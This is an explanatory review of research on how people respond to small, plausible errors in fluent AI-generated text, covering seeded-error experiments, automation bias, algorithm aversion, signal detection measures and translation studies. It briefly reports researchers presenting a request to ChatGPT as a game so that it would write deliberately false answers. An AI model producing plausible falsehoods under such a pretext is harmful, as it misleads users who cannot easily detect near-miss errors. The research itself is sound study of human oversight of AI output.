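# How people respond to small, plausible errors in fluent AI output

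## What is a near-miss error, and what can a reader do with it?

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, write fluent text on almost any subject, meaning text that reads smoothly and naturally whether or not it is true. *Plausibility as Failure* (Oliveira, Zagalo and colleagues, 2025) points out that training a model to predict the next word rewards coherence and plausibility over accuracy. A wrong answer therefore tends to read as smoothly as a right one, and much of it may be correct. Psychologists, computer scientists and specialists in human factors (the study of how people work with machines) have run experiments to see whether people miss the error in such an answer, explain it away, check it or reject the answer, and whether they treat a glaring error differently.

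In one of these experiments, Nahar, Seo and colleagues (*Fakes of Varying Shades*, 2024) had ChatGPT write three versions of each answer. One answer is about the colour of the sun seen from space. In the correct version, the sun is white. In the slightly wrong version it has, "surprisingly", a "pale violet hue". In the absurd version it is "a brilliant shade of neon green", and the text mentions a "closely guarded secret of space agencies worldwide".

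The violet sun is a near-miss error: an error in an output that is otherwise right or plausible, so that the wrong part lies close to what a correct answer would say. The neon-green sun is a blatant error, one that most readers would recognise at once. An error also counts as blatant when a visible signal gives it away, such as a failed test in a piece of software. (Safety engineers use "near miss" for an accident narrowly avoided, which is a different idea.)

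Both errors about the sun are seeded, meaning that the experimenters inserted them on purpose and so know whether each answer is correct. Without seeding, someone has to find a model's real errors first, and can't count the ones that everybody overlooks. But seeded errors may not resemble the ones a model makes unprompted. Nahar and colleagues had to present the task to ChatGPT as a game before it would write the false versions.

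### Distance, conspicuousness, harm and cost of checking

People who call an error "small" may have any of four properties in mind, and studies often vary several of them at once.

The size of an error is easiest to state when the output is a number. *EduPanel* (2026) describes an AI judge that rates teaching videos, and its test included planted ratings that were off by 2, 3 or 4 points. Prose has no such scale, so if something is white, violet and neon green are both wrong, and violet seems closer because readers find it more believable.

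Conspicuousness is how readily a reader notices that something is wrong, and it depends on the reader as well as the error. Students in *AI Hallucination from Students' Perspective* (2026) reported catching obvious errors in familiar subjects and missing subtle ones, such as flawed reasoning, in subjects they knew less well. Their accounts leave out any errors they never discovered. Nahar and colleagues define a minor fabrication as one that readers cannot instantly identify and a major one as "substantial and noticeable". If readers then doubt the major fabrications more, that result partly follows from the definitions. The neon-green answer also differs in tone, so a reader who knows no astronomy could still doubt the part about the space agencies' secret.

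A tiny written error can do more harm than an absurd one like the neon-green sun, which hurts nobody. The medication-safety institute ISMP (2024) warns against writing "1.0 mg", because a reader who misses the decimal point will read it as 10 mg, and against ".5 mg", which can be misread as 5 mg. *Dose error reduction software in medication safety risk management*, a study of incident reports from a neonatal intensive care unit, includes a case in which staff set a pump to 0.3 mL per hour instead of the prescribed 0.03 for norepinephrine, a drug that raises blood pressure. People made these errors, but an AI-written dose can be wrong by the same single character. Whether such an error counts as small depends on how it is measured, because the two pump settings differ by only one zero on the page but by a factor of ten in quantity.

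Some outputs take more time and effort to check than others. A reader can confirm the colour of the sun with one search, but other checks take real work, and people do less of them. In *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids* (Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch, 2012), engineering students supervised a simulated life-support system while an automated aid diagnosed its faults. The students looked up almost all the readings they needed to verify a diagnosis when the fault was simple or of medium complexity. They checked less when the fault was complex and verification also meant trying out control actions, especially if they worked with the most highly automated version of the aid. Oliveira and colleagues report something similar for chatbot answers, where evaluators relied more on surface cues as the tasks grew denser. But they also changed the rating instrument in each of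 their three rounds, so density may not be the whole cause.

Task difficulty is separate from all four. In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026) showed people an AI tool that failed on either the simplest or the most complex diagrams in a set. A failure on a simple diagram may look foolish, but it isn't necessarily a small error.

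### Five responses

A reader told that the sun has a "pale violet hue" may notice nothing wrong and believe it. A reader who senses that something doesn't fit can resolve the doubt in the AI's favour. This is called charitable reinterpretation, and it takes two forms. In silent repair, the reader takes the output to mean the correct statement it nearly is. Someone who knows that the sun is white might read "pale violet hue" as a loose way of saying whitish and still believe that it is white. In accommodation, the reader accepts the wrong claim by finding an interpretation that allows it or by doubting their own knowledge. They might suppose that the violet only shows outside the atmosphere, or that their school textbook simplified. The reader can also reject the answer outright, or check it by rereading, testing or consulting a source. Such checking is generally called scrutiny, and it can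 end in acceptance or rejection.

A reader who silently repairs the error ends up with the correct information but doesn't report the mistake, so the next reader encounters it too. A reader who accommodates the error ends up wrong, though not because they weren't paying attention.

Many studies record only whether people accept an output or act on it. Readers who overlooked the error, repaired it or accommodated it can all be recorded the same way, so an acceptance rate of 40%, for example, could reflect very different mixtures of the three. The difference matters for any remedy, because highlighting the doubtful passage might help a person who overlooked the error but would do little for someone who saw it and trusted the AI over their own judgment.

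In their second experiment, Manzey and colleagues examined why students accepted wrong advice. At the end of the session, the aid gave each of 88 students a wrong diagnosis. The researchers stopped the simulation as soon as the student accepted or rejected it, then asked what the student had looked at. Eleven students had followed the wrong advice. Six of them had not opened all the readings they needed. Four had opened all of them but could not correctly report what they had seen; three of these remembered a normal nitrogen flow when the display had shown a much lower one. Only one student was aware of all the contradictory readings and still followed the aid, and that student could not give a clear reason. Manzey and colleagues interpret the four failures of recall as looking without seeing. The questionnaire cannot quite rule out that a student noticed the low value and later misremembered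 it to fit the diagnosis, but inattention is the simpler explanation, since only 4 of the 77 students who caught the error had similar trouble remembering.

Conversation logs also can't show whether a user who didn't react to an error noticed it. *Invisible failures in human-AI interactions* (2026) sorts failed chatbot conversations by the user's behaviour. A failure is visible if the user noticed and reacted, for instance by correcting the AI or repeating the request. It is invisible if the user "did not catch it or react to it", and mixed if a conversation contains both kinds. According to the labelling instructions, in an invisible failure "the user walks away with a false sense of success". That is true of a user who noticed nothing, but a user who corrected a wrong date without telling the AI would leave the same trace in the log and have no false belief.

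Even a direct record of what people did can mislead if it doesn't show whether they noticed an error. The experts in *EduPanel* flagged 44% of the planted errors when asked how far they agreed with each AI output. They could also revise their own ratings after seeing the AI's, but an expert who spots a wrong AI rating has good reason to leave their own alone. They revised 21% of their ratings where the AI's was a planted error and 17% where it was correct, so the revisions alone might suggest that they hardly noticed the errors.

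### Detection rates, false alarms and sensitivity

Researchers also differ in what they ask people. Nahar and colleagues asked people to rate accuracy on a five-point scale, which measures belief. Anthis and colleagues asked how much people would pay to use the AI tool, which measures reliance. When people have to say whether an output is wrong, researchers usually report the detection rate, which is the share of actual errors that people identify.

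A detection rate means little by itself, because a reader who calls every answer wrong catches 100% of the errors without telling good answers from bad. A study therefore needs to include correct outputs and count how often people judge them to be wrong (false alarms).

Signal detection theory, which psychologists first applied to perception, combines the two figures. *Calculation of signal detection theory measures* (Stanislaw and Todorov, 1999) gives the standard account, which applies to AI errors as follows. Every output seems wrong to the reader to some degree. Errors seem more wrong on average than correct outputs do, but the two ranges overlap. The reader calls an output wrong when this impression exceeds a threshold, called the criterion. A suspicious reader sets a low criterion, and so catches more errors but also calls more correct outputs wrong. Sensitivity is how well the reader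 distinguishes wrong outputs from correct ones, regardless of where the criterion is set.

The common measure of sensitivity is d′ (read "d-prime"):

d′ = z(hits) − z(false alarms)

"Hits" here means the detection rate. The function z converts a proportion into a position on the normal (bell-shaped) curve, measured in standard deviations, so 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes about 1, and 10% becomes about −1.28. Suppose that the impression of wrongness has a mean of 0 for correct outputs and d′ for errors, with a standard deviation of 1 for both, and that the reader's criterion is c. Then z(false alarms) is −c and z(hits) is d′ − c. Subtracting the first from the second leaves d′, which does not depend on how suspicious the reader is. A d′ of 0 means that the reader cannot tell errors from correct outputs.

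The following figures are invented.

| Invented case | Errors caught | False alarms | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Larger errors | 53% | 10% | 1.36 |
| Near-miss errors | 29% | 10% | 0.73 |
| Near-miss errors, suspicious reader | 45% | 20% | 0.72 |

With false alarms at 10%, the fall in the detection rate from 53% to 29% is a loss of sensitivity, meaning that near-miss errors are harder to tell from correct answers. Suppose that something, perhaps a warning label, then makes the reader more suspicious, and the detection rate rises from 29% to 45% while false alarms double to 20%. d′ has not improved, so the reader is warier but no better at telling errors from correct answers. Someone who looked only at the detection rate would wrongly conclude that the reader had improved.

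In *EduPanel*, experts caught 29% of the planted errors that were 2 points off, 41% of those 3 points off and 55% of those 4 points off, and raised false alarms on 10% of the correct outputs. Using that false-alarm rate for all three error sizes, the formula gives a d′ of about 0.73, 1.05 and 1.41.

According to Stanislaw and Todorov, d′ is independent of suspicion only if impressions of wrongness are normally distributed with the same spread for both kinds of output. Researchers can check this with graded ratings, but not with yes-or-no verdicts. Graded ratings also let them calculate hits and false alarms at several criteria and plot one against the other. The area under the resulting curve also measures sensitivity, from 0.5 for guesswork to 1 for perfect discrimination. This measure is useful for blatant errors, because if people catch every one, z(hits) is infinite and d′ has no usable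 value.

Confusing suspicion with sensitivity can lead people to choose the wrong remedy. Factory inspectors tend to find fewer faulty items as a shift goes on. According to Stanislaw and Todorov, this is usually because their criterion has moved. Remedies for a shifted criterion would fail if the inspectors had instead become worse at telling good items from bad.

### Automation bias and algorithm aversion

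Two research traditions, both older than today's chatbots, lead to opposite expectations about near-miss errors.

Automation bias is the tendency to follow a machine's advice instead of looking for evidence oneself. Manzey and colleagues credit the term to Kathleen Mosier and Linda Skitka, who used it in 1996. *Automation*, Skitka's report for NASA, compared students who did simulated flight tasks with and without an automated monitoring aid. The aid failed to report six of 100 events, and students who had it missed 2.44 of those six on average, compared with 0.18 for students without it. On six other events the aid gave a wrong instruction, and the students followed it 3.92 times on average, although they knew that the aid could be wrong and that their gauges were always accurate. Parasuraman and Manzey (2010) concluded in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* that the bias affects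 experts as well as novices. Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, reviews clinical studies in which readers' accuracy fell when the AI was wrong. On this view, people will fail to catch near-miss errors.

Algorithm aversion is the tendency to abandon a machine after seeing it err, more readily than one would abandon a person. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) introduced the term in *Algorithm Aversion* to explain why people kept preferring human forecasters even though statistical formulas had been outperforming them in studies since the 1950s. For example, a driver may shrug off their own wrong turn but lose faith in a GPS that makes the same mistake. In five experiments, participants first saw a statistical model's forecasts, a human's, both or neither, then chose whose forecasts would decide their bonus. Those who had seen the model perform, and therefore err, chose it less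 often, even when they had seen it outperform the human. On this view, a single error could lead a user to abandon an AI system, though in the later experiments of *Understanding Algorithm Aversion* the aversion disappeared as the AI's reported error became smaller.

Timing partly explains the conflict. Skitka's students had to find the aid's errors themselves by checking their gauges. Dietvorst and colleagues showed the true outcome beside the model's forecasts, so nobody could overlook a miss. A chatbot's answer doesn't come with the correct answer beside it, so aversion to a near-miss error can begin only once the reader has noticed it.

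## Are small errors in AI text caught less often than large ones?

People catch near-miss errors less often than blatant ones in experiments that show them both kinds. On average, though, they still believe near-miss errors less than correct answers. The size of these differences depends on which questions the experimenters ask and how they write the errors.

The most direct test is the experiment with the violet and neon-green suns. In January 2024, Nahar and colleagues recruited 507 adults in the United States through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research, and kept the 419 whose submissions were usable. Each participant read ChatGPT's answers to 18 of 54 general questions in random order. Six answers were correct, six had a near-miss error and six had a blatant error. Participants could like, dislike or share each answer, and then rated its accuracy from 1 ("completely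 inaccurate") to 5 ("completely accurate").

Correct answers received an average of 3.99, near-miss errors 3.21 and blatant errors 2.43. Participants did discount near-miss errors, but only half as much as blatant ones.

The researchers also scored each rating as right or wrong. A 4 or 5 was right for a correct answer, and a 1 or 2 was right for an error. A 3 meant "unsure" and always counted as wrong. By this standard, participants were right about 72.28% of the correct answers, 52.94% of the blatant errors and only 28.56% of the near-miss errors. They were unsure about 23.55% of the near-miss errors. Subtracting the unsure ratings from those counted as wrong shows that participants believed 47.89% of the near-miss errors and 24.98% of the blatant ones, and judged 8.31% of the correct answers to be inaccurate.

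Without a warning, participants in the study by Nahar and colleagues rarely called anything inaccurate, but when they did, they were much more likely to be rating an error than a correct answer. Nahar and colleagues describe this detection as near or below chance, which they put at 40% because two of the five ratings counted as right. That comparison understates how well the participants did, because someone who picked ratings at random would catch 40% of the errors but would also call 40% of the correct answers inaccurate.

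About half of them saw a warning with every answer: "The responses may contain inaccurate information about people, places, or facts." The table compares the two groups. The false alarms, d′ and the shares that people believed are calculated from the published percentages.

| Answers | Average rating | Believed | Unsure | Judged inaccurate | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, no warning | 3.98 | 72.5% | 18.9% | 8.6% | |
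| Correct, warning | 4.00 | 72.1% | 19.9% | 8.0% | |
| Near-miss, no warning | 3.29 | 50.1% | 24.6% | 25.3% | 0.70 |
| Near-miss, warning | 3.13 | 45.8% | 22.5% | 31.8% | 0.93 |
| Blatant, no warning | 2.56 | 27.3% | 24.3% | 48.4% | 1.32 |
| Blatant, warning | 2.30 | 22.7% | 19.9% | 57.4% | 1.59 |

The warning modestly improved sensitivity, since detection rose while false alarms stayed at about 8%. Even with the warning, people believed almost half of the near-miss errors. The gain also depends on how "unsure" ratings are counted. If they count as judgments that something is wrong, d′ for near-miss errors rises only from about 0.59 to 0.69. These values come from group totals, so they only approximate individual readers' sensitivity. Near-miss errors remain harder to detect than blatant ones under either way of counting.

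Participants' likes and dislikes followed the same order as their ratings. They liked 71% of the correct answers and disliked 10%, compared with 52% and 28% for near-miss errors and 34% and 48% for blatant ones. Nahar and colleagues modelled the like and dislike buttons on those in ChatGPT, whose developer uses such clicks to improve its models. Near-miss errors received almost twice as many likes as dislikes, so such feedback would on balance reward them. The warning led people to dislike more of the errors but had no significant effect on likes or shares.

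### Why the blatant errors were easier to doubt

The blatant answers were further from the truth than the near-miss ones, and some also contained lurid additions such as the space agencies' secret. For the near-miss answers, the researchers had told ChatGPT to change minor details or add "an exciting twist" while keeping the answer believable. When participants later picked their reasons for doubting answers from a list, about 71% chose unverifiable claims, 58% logical errors and 58% a lack of common sense. Readers can notice any of these signs without knowing the right answer, and near-miss answers contain fewer of them.

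People seem to rely on similar signs outside the laboratory. In *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (2025), 68% of respondents said they had come across false AI output, and 58% of those said they recognized it by its poor content quality. Such reports leave out errors that people missed. As one respondent said, "I haven't noticed them, but I can't rule out being affected".

An error can also bring an answer closer to what people already believe, or take it further away. One question in the experiment was how Napoleon's height compared with that of other men of his time. The correct answer puts him at 5 feet 6.5 inches, slightly below average. The near-miss version puts him at 5 feet 4 inches and "notably shorter" than average, close to the popular myth that he was tiny. The blatant version puts him at 7 feet 2 inches. Anyone who believes the myth will find the near-miss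 error more convincing than the truth, and not only because the error is small.

### The selection problem

Nahar and colleagues took their questions, including one about Napoleon's height, from TruthfulQA, a collection designed to test whether language models repeat popular falsehoods. Others were about why matadors wave red capes, whether there is gravity on the International Space Station and what happens if you type your PIN backwards into a cash machine. Many people already have a wrong answer to such questions in mind before they read anything.

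Choosing questions in this way can distort a result. Suppose researchers have 100 questions, each with one right and one wrong answer. Most people find the right answer more convincing for 70 questions and the wrong answer more convincing for the other 30. Over the whole set, people favour the truth. If the researchers keep only those 30 questions because they are the hardest, people will appear to prefer falsehoods. The same thing would happen if a person had written the answers, so the result is not evidence that the AI's writing is persuasive.

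The effect arises because a true statement can be harder to believe than a false one. *Revisiting the Plausibility Effect in Remembering Truth and Falsity* gives the example of someone hearing for the first time that dolphins are mammals, even though they live in the sea and look more like fish. An experiment that used many such truths would make almost any plausible error look dangerous.

In Nahar and colleagues' experiment, participants still rated the correct answers highest, so the choice of questions did not reverse the order of the ratings. Hard questions alone also cannot explain why participants believed near-miss errors more than blatant ones, since both were answers to the same questions. But the detection rate of 28.56% applies to this set of questions, and people might catch far more near-miss errors on subjects they know well. The researchers expect the figures to vary with the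 subject. They chose not to ask participants whether they knew the answers, because asking might have made everyone more careful, so they cannot tell participants who overlooked an error from those who had no way of recognising it.

One remedy is to test people's knowledge well in advance. *More than true or false* describes an experiment in which Fazio and colleagues asked participants simple questions, such as which ocean is the largest. Two weeks later, the participants read stories that contained plausible errors about the same facts. This design lets researchers look separately at people who knew the right answer beforehand.

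Researchers could also grade errors for plausibility before showing them to readers, instead of relying on a prompt that asks for "subtle" or "noticeable" ones. *Wrong Answers Can Also Be Useful* (Mozafari, Abdallah and colleagues, 2025) describes a collection of 100,000 wrong answers to 10,000 questions, each scored for plausibility. If the question asks for the capital of the United States, for example, New York is a more plausible wrong answer than Memphis. A language model produced the scores using two methods, which agreed only moderately well, with correlations of about 0.62 to 0.65. Experimenters would still need to check that human readers find the same answers plausible.

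### A second experiment with newer models

The 2024 answers came from GPT-3.5, already an old model when the results appeared. *Catch Me if You Search* (Nahar, Lee and colleagues, 2025) repeated the comparison with answers from GPT-4, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Llama 3.1, which are also no longer current. The 560 participants each rated nine answers, again to questions from TruthfulQA. Those who saw only the questions and answers rated correct answers 3.98 on average, near-miss errors 3.66 and blatant errors 3.01.

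The order is the same as before, but the gaps are smaller. Near-miss errors scored 0.32 points below correct answers, compared with 0.69 among the unwarned participants in 2024. The newer models may have written more convincing errors. But the researchers also replaced the game with plain instructions for writing the errors, and each participant rated half as many answers, so it is unclear which change narrowed the gaps.

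This time the participants also rated their confidence in their own judgments from 1 to 5. They were most confident about correct answers (3.91), less confident about blatant errors (3.74) and least confident about near-miss errors (3.53). Many of them evidently accepted a near-miss error with some hesitation. People who said they liked complex problems and analytical thinking rated blatant errors lower than other people did, but not near-miss errors. Even so, they were more confident in all their ratings.

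Two other groups could consult web search results, which the researchers either supplied or asked them to find. The results included a correct answer about nine times out of ten, but many readers still did not reject near-miss errors. These errors received average ratings of 3.37 and 3.42, above the midpoint of the scale, while ratings for blatant errors fell to about 2.6.

### Plausible and implausible falsehoods in stories

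Psychologists studied near-miss errors in text before chatbots existed, using short stories that contained false statements. These studies usually measure what readers later remember or repeat, rather than whether they notice the error while reading.

*Pilgrims sailing the Titanic* (Hinze, Slaten and colleagues, 2014) compared plausible falsehoods with implausible ones. *Facts from Fiction* (Houts, 2021), a master's thesis that builds on this work, reports that readers accepted the plausible falsehoods almost as readily as the truth. After reading a plausible falsehood, they were less able to answer a general-knowledge question on the subject. Implausible falsehoods were less likely to mislead them.

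Houts ran a similar experiment and analysed the answers of 128 students. Each of 18 stories ended with a claim that was true, a "small lie" or a "big lie". In one story, the world's largest ocean was the Pacific, the Atlantic or the Red Sea. After about two minutes on a puzzle, the students took a general-knowledge test on which they could leave questions blank. They repeated small lies more often than big ones, but they did not get significantly fewer questions right after small lies than after big ones.

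These two results are compatible, because a student who doesn't know the largest ocean gets the question wrong either way. After reading about the Atlantic they may write "Atlantic", and after reading about the Red Sea they may leave a blank or write something else. The small lie would then affect the choice of wrong answer more than the number of wrong answers. Some students might also have guessed the Atlantic without the story, but Houts did not include a version that left the fact out, so there is no way to tell how many.

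For the general-knowledge claims, Houts used only facts that at least 41.7% of people had known in earlier testing. This reduces the selection problem, but many students may still not have known a particular fact.

The experiment also tested whether blatant errors put readers on their guard. Before the final claim, each story made two others, which were either both true or both big lies, such as the Pilgrims sailing on the Titanic. Houts expected the big lies to make readers distrust the narrator and resist a small lie that followed, but they had no significant effect on how often students repeated later falsehoods. They did make students less likely to benefit from a later true claim, with almost 10 percentage points fewer correct answers than when the whole story was true. The sample was smaller than the 180 students that Houts had calculated were needed, so the experiment may have missed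 a modest protective effect.

Blatant errors may make smaller ones more believable. Scientific American's *How Blatantly False Headlines Can Distort What We Believe In* reports five experiments, with nearly 5,500 participants, in which people who had seen blatantly false headlines were more likely to believe unrelated, more ambiguous falsehoods. Every participant in both AI experiments saw blatant errors mixed with near-miss ones, so a claim about a neon-green sun could have made one about Napoleon's height seem sensible. But two thirds of the answers in the AI experiments were false, far more than a chatbot user would expect, which may have made people warier. An experiment that showed each person only one kind of error among mostly correct answers would avoid both problems.

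People sometimes forget that a plausible statement is false even after being told so. *Revisiting the Plausibility Effect* describes an experiment by Vorms and colleagues in which people learned whether statements were true or false and later had to remember which. For plausible statements, they remembered "true" correctly more often than "false". Implausible statements showed the opposite pattern, though less strongly. Readers may therefore be more likely to forget the correction of a near-miss error than that of an absurd claim. Correcting errors during reading seems to help. When Rapp, Hinze and colleagues (2014) asked readers to do this, they made substantially fewer mistakes afterwards.

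### Errors in machine translation

Translation research separates how noticeable an error is from how much it changes the meaning, two properties that the AI answers about the sun and Napoleon combined. A smooth translation can get the meaning wrong where a clumsy one is accurate enough to use.

Martindale and Carpuat (2018), in *Fluency Over Adequacy*, showed 89 people five machine-translated news passages. Everyone saw the same passages except the fourth, which was a good translation, a clumsy one or a fluent but misleading one. After each passage, participants saw a human translation and reported how much they trusted the system. They reacted strongly to the clumsy passage and much less to the misleading one. Martindale and Carpuat had expected the misleading passage to reduce trust the most, because participants would see from the human translation that they had been deceived.

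That result concerns trust and cannot give a detection rate. To make sure participants had taken in the misleading meaning, the researchers kept only those whose answer to a question matched the mistranslation. Readers also had good reason to trust the clumsy passage less, because it was so hard to follow that half of those who had answered the other questions correctly got its question wrong.

In *Toward Machine Translation Literacy*, Xiao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) gave 452 visitors to a language museum in Washington a task in which a translation error could lead them to the wrong choice. To help a fictional Spanish speaker find a lost item, visitors read a message in Spanish with an English translation, said whether the translation seemed correct, and chose which of two pictures matched the message. The first and last of the four translations were correct. The middle two contained one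 of three kinds of error, depending on the visitor's group: awkward wording that did not affect the choice, a wrong meaning that did not affect it, or a wrong meaning that pointed to the wrong picture.

One awkward translation called a string instrument a "bristle instrument", but a reader could still pick out the picture of instruments behind glass. One misleading translation turned the Spanish for "I stepped on letters and signs of many languages" into "Write letters and signs of many languages". Only the verb is badly wrong and the English is readable, but it leads the reader to the picture of a wall of handwritten notes instead of a floor covered in lettering.

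Visitors with some knowledge of Spanish, who made up 78% of the sample, noticed the awkward wording but not the errors of meaning. Those with high proficiency noticed all three kinds of error. Those with no Spanish did not reliably notice any of them, even the awkward wording, which other English speakers had spotted from the English alone. The two smaller groups had only 36 and 63 members, divided among the three kinds of error, so their results are less certain.

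The misleading errors led visitors with little or no Spanish to choose the wrong picture more often, but the type of error had no significant effect on how confident people were in their choice. Visitors learned after each choice whether it was right. Those who had seen misleading errors were more likely to report comparing the English with the Spanish, but this did not help them choose correctly unless they knew Spanish well.

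## Does fluent, confident wording itself hide errors?

In the museum experiment, visitors who knew some Spanish noticed awkward English but missed wrong meanings in readable English. This doesn't establish that smooth wording hides errors, because the awkward and readable translations contained different mistakes, and the visitors may have been reacting to those rather than to the wording. A cleaner test would keep the error the same and change only the style.

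Such a test also needs correct answers in each style. Without them, researchers can't tell whether smooth or confident wording makes people worse at telling true answers from false ones (lower sensitivity) or only makes them more likely to believe any answer (a shifted criterion).

### Fluent and clumsy translations

The 2018 pilot by Martindale and Carpuat was an early attempt to compare fluent errors with clumsy ones. Average trust in the translation system fell from 3.50 to 2.31 among people who saw a clumsy passage, then recovered with the next good translation. Trust fell by only 0.21 among people who saw a fluent but misleading passage, which was not significantly different from the change among people who saw only good translations.

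Seeing a human translation did not lower these readers' opinion of the misleading passage, which they rated 3.00 before and 3.11 afterwards. Some may not have realised that it had misled them, since Martindale and Carpuat tested whether people understood the machine translation but not the human one. The pilot also doesn't isolate the effect of wording, because it used only one passage of each kind and the clumsy one scored fairly low for accuracy as well as fluency.

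Later researchers looked more closely at how people judge translations they can't check. *Machine Translation Believability* (Martindale, Duh and Carpuat, 2021) studied believability rather than trust, because readers who don't know the original language have to judge a translation by how likely its meaning seems to be right. Robertson and Díaz (2022) collected 19 text conversations in which pairs of people acted out job and housing scenarios through machine translation. Participants marked translations that confused them and afterwards saw the original messages beside the translations. Xiao and colleagues cite this research as evidence that people use fluency as a shortcut for judging a translation's overall quality.

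In their museum experiment, Xiao and colleagues asked visitors to rate how willing they were to use the translator again, on a five-point scale. Willingness averaged 2.81 after awkward wording that did not affect the task, 2.90 after errors that pointed to the wrong picture, and 3.00 after errors in meaning that did no harm. These differences are small, so harmless awkwardness put people off about as much as errors that made them fail the task.

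Readers have some reason to judge accuracy by fluency. Martindale and Carpuat note that fluency and accuracy scores for translations are highly correlated. Of 43,911 segments from systems in a 2016 translation competition, only 434 (about 1%) were fluent but misleading, so clumsy wording was a useful warning sign. But a chatbot's wrong answers tend to read as smoothly as its right ones, so fluency does little to help readers tell them apart.

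### A confident tone

In *Critical or Compliant?*, Park, Deng and colleagues (2025) came closer to varying the wording alone. They studied chain-of-thought explanations, in which an AI model sets out its reasoning step by step before giving an answer. GPT-4V, a model that can interpret images, wrote explanations for 400 social situations, each presented as a picture with a short text. Every explanation ended with a verdict on whether the behaviour was morally acceptable. A second model and two human annotators checked that the reasoning was sound.

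The researchers then made small changes to some of the explanations to create three kinds of error. For omissions, they deleted an important sentence and smoothed over the gap. For contradictions, they rewrote a sentence to contradict its original meaning. For hallucinations, they added a plausible detail that appeared in neither the picture nor the text. All three are near-miss errors because the rest of the explanation stayed intact.

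Separately, they varied the tone by swapping a few words, which hardly changed the length. Hedged versions used words such as "might" and "perhaps", neutral ones used "likely" or "suggests", and confident ones used "definitely" or "it is evident that". Each of 800 participants read one explanation, said whether its reasoning contained a factual or logical error, and then rated how much they agreed with the verdict and how much they would trust the system to make similar judgments. The d′ values in the table are calculated from the published percentages.

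| Explanation | Participants who reported an error | d′ | Agreement (1–7) | Trust (1–7) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | 15.5% | | 4.21 | 3.23 |
| Omission | 39.4% | 0.75 | 4.00 | 2.86 |
| Contradiction | 69.0% | 1.51 | 3.52 | 2.33 |
| Hallucination | 66.3% | 1.44 | 3.38 | 2.22 |

Omissions were the hardest to catch, probably because a reader can point to a contradiction or an invented detail, but nothing on the page marks a missing step. Readers may also supply the step themselves or think it too obvious to mention. Park and colleagues acknowledge that participants may not have considered some omissions to be errors. If so, the low detection rate partly reflects disagreement about what counts as an error.

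AI models had the same difficulty. When Park and colleagues put the same question to six models, the models caught 30–68% of the omissions, compared with 70–94% of the contradictions. In another test, a model given definitions of the three error types caught 79% of omissions and wrongly flagged 20% of sound explanations. Telling it to look specifically for missing premises raised those figures to 90% and 50%. Its d′, a measure of how well it distinguished flawed explanations from sound ones, fell from about 1.65 to 1.28.

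Participants reported errors in 50.4% of the hedged explanations, 47.0% of the neutral ones and 40.5% of the confident ones. Agreement and trust barely changed with tone. Park and colleagues conclude that a confident tone suppresses scrutiny. But all three figures are lower than 58%, the average for the flawed explanations alone, so they appear to include the sound explanations too. Part of the drop with a confident tone may therefore be due to participants reporting fewer errors in sound explanations, which would be an improvement.

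A confident tone might make people less suspicious without changing their sensitivity to errors (d′). By a rough calculation from the table, moving their criterion by about 0.3 standard deviations in this way would lower reports of errors from about 50% to 40% overall and false alarms from about 18% to 11%. The averages therefore can't show whether confidence made errors harder to recognise. However, Park and colleagues report that the effect was strongest for omissions, which might indicate a real loss of sensitivity to that type of error.

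The verdict had a larger effect than the tone. Each situation had a reference verdict based on the consensus of human annotators, and half of the explanations argued for the opposite one. When the verdict matched the reference, participants reported an error in 4% of sound explanations and 55% of those with a contradiction. When it did not match, the figures rose to 27% and 82%. People seem to become suspicious of all the reasoning when they dislike its conclusion, since d′ for contradictions was lower when the verdict did not match (about 1.5 instead of 1.9). However, someone who rejects a verdict could reasonably suspect a flaw in the argument for it, even if the annotators found none.

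If confident wording causes people to miss an error, it can do harm without raising trust, because they keep trusting the system about as much as if its reasoning were sound. Among participants who read a flawed explanation, those who reported no error gave the system an average trust rating of 3.12, close to the 3.23 for sound explanations. Those who reported an error gave it 1.99.

### Longer answers and supporting arguments

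A long explanation gives a reader more to check, but it may also look more thorough. In *Not Too Short, Not Too Long*, Friedman, Wang and colleagues (2026) showed 24 people, most of them in professional jobs, 15 questions from a modified version of the Watson–Glaser test of critical thinking. One question was whether a statement about free speech in modern democracies depends on a particular assumption about the past. Each question came with ChatGPT's analysis and yes-or-no conclusion, and participants judged whether its response was correct.

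Seven of the 15 responses contained a planted error. The researchers changed only the conclusion, so that it no longer followed from the reasoning. They grouped the responses, which ran from 42 to 150 words, into short, medium and long. Using a statistical model, they estimated that participants rejected 24.5% of the short wrong responses, 54.2% of the medium ones and 30.7% of the long ones. Participants also rejected 28.5% of the short correct responses, 18.9% of the medium ones and 20.5% of the long ones.

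Taken at face value, these figures mean that people could not tell right from wrong in short responses, did fairly well with medium ones and did poorly with long ones, which would be a difference in sensitivity. But there were only seven wrong responses across the three lengths, so the medium ones may have belonged to easier questions. The estimates are also imprecise, with 95% confidence intervals of 13–42% for short wrong responses and 36–71% for medium ones. Friedman and colleagues did not set the lengths independently, and longer responses took more time to read.

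The low detection rates are more informative than the comparison between short and long responses. Every planted error contradicted the reasoning just above it, and some participants noticed. One wrote that "there is a switch at the end". Yet people missed most of the errors in both short and long responses. An early look at their written comments suggests that they often trusted the step-by-step reasoning and accepted the conclusion. The questions were abstract, and no comparison group answered them without AI, so it is unclear how many participants could have worked out the right answer alone.

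*Arguments that Alter Minds* (Palta, Wiegreffe and colleagues, 2025) tested whether an AI-written argument changes how plausible an answer seems. The study used 100 everyday questions, half about social situations and half about general common sense, each with a right answer and a wrong one. The wrong answers were still technically possible. A dropped glass will probably break, for example, but one could argue that it might bounce because it could land on a trampoline. GPT-4o wrote one argument for and one against each answer. For each combination of answer and argument, five people rated the answer from 1 ("impossible") to 5 ("very likely").

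| Argument shown | Social: right answer | Social: wrong answer | General: right answer | General: wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.10 | 2.34 | 4.35 | 2.41 |
| In favour | 3.84 | 2.81 | 3.91 | 2.86 |
| Against | 2.72 | 1.85 | 3.28 | 1.96 |
| Both | 3.36 | 2.39 | 3.70 | 2.24 |

When the AI argued for an answer, people found wrong answers more plausible and right answers less plausible. The gap between them shrank from 1.76 to 1.03 points for the social questions and from 1.94 to 1.05 for the general ones, so people distinguished less sharply between right and wrong answers. Palta and colleagues suggest that people were suspicious when the AI argued for something obvious, because defending a claim implies that it needs defending.

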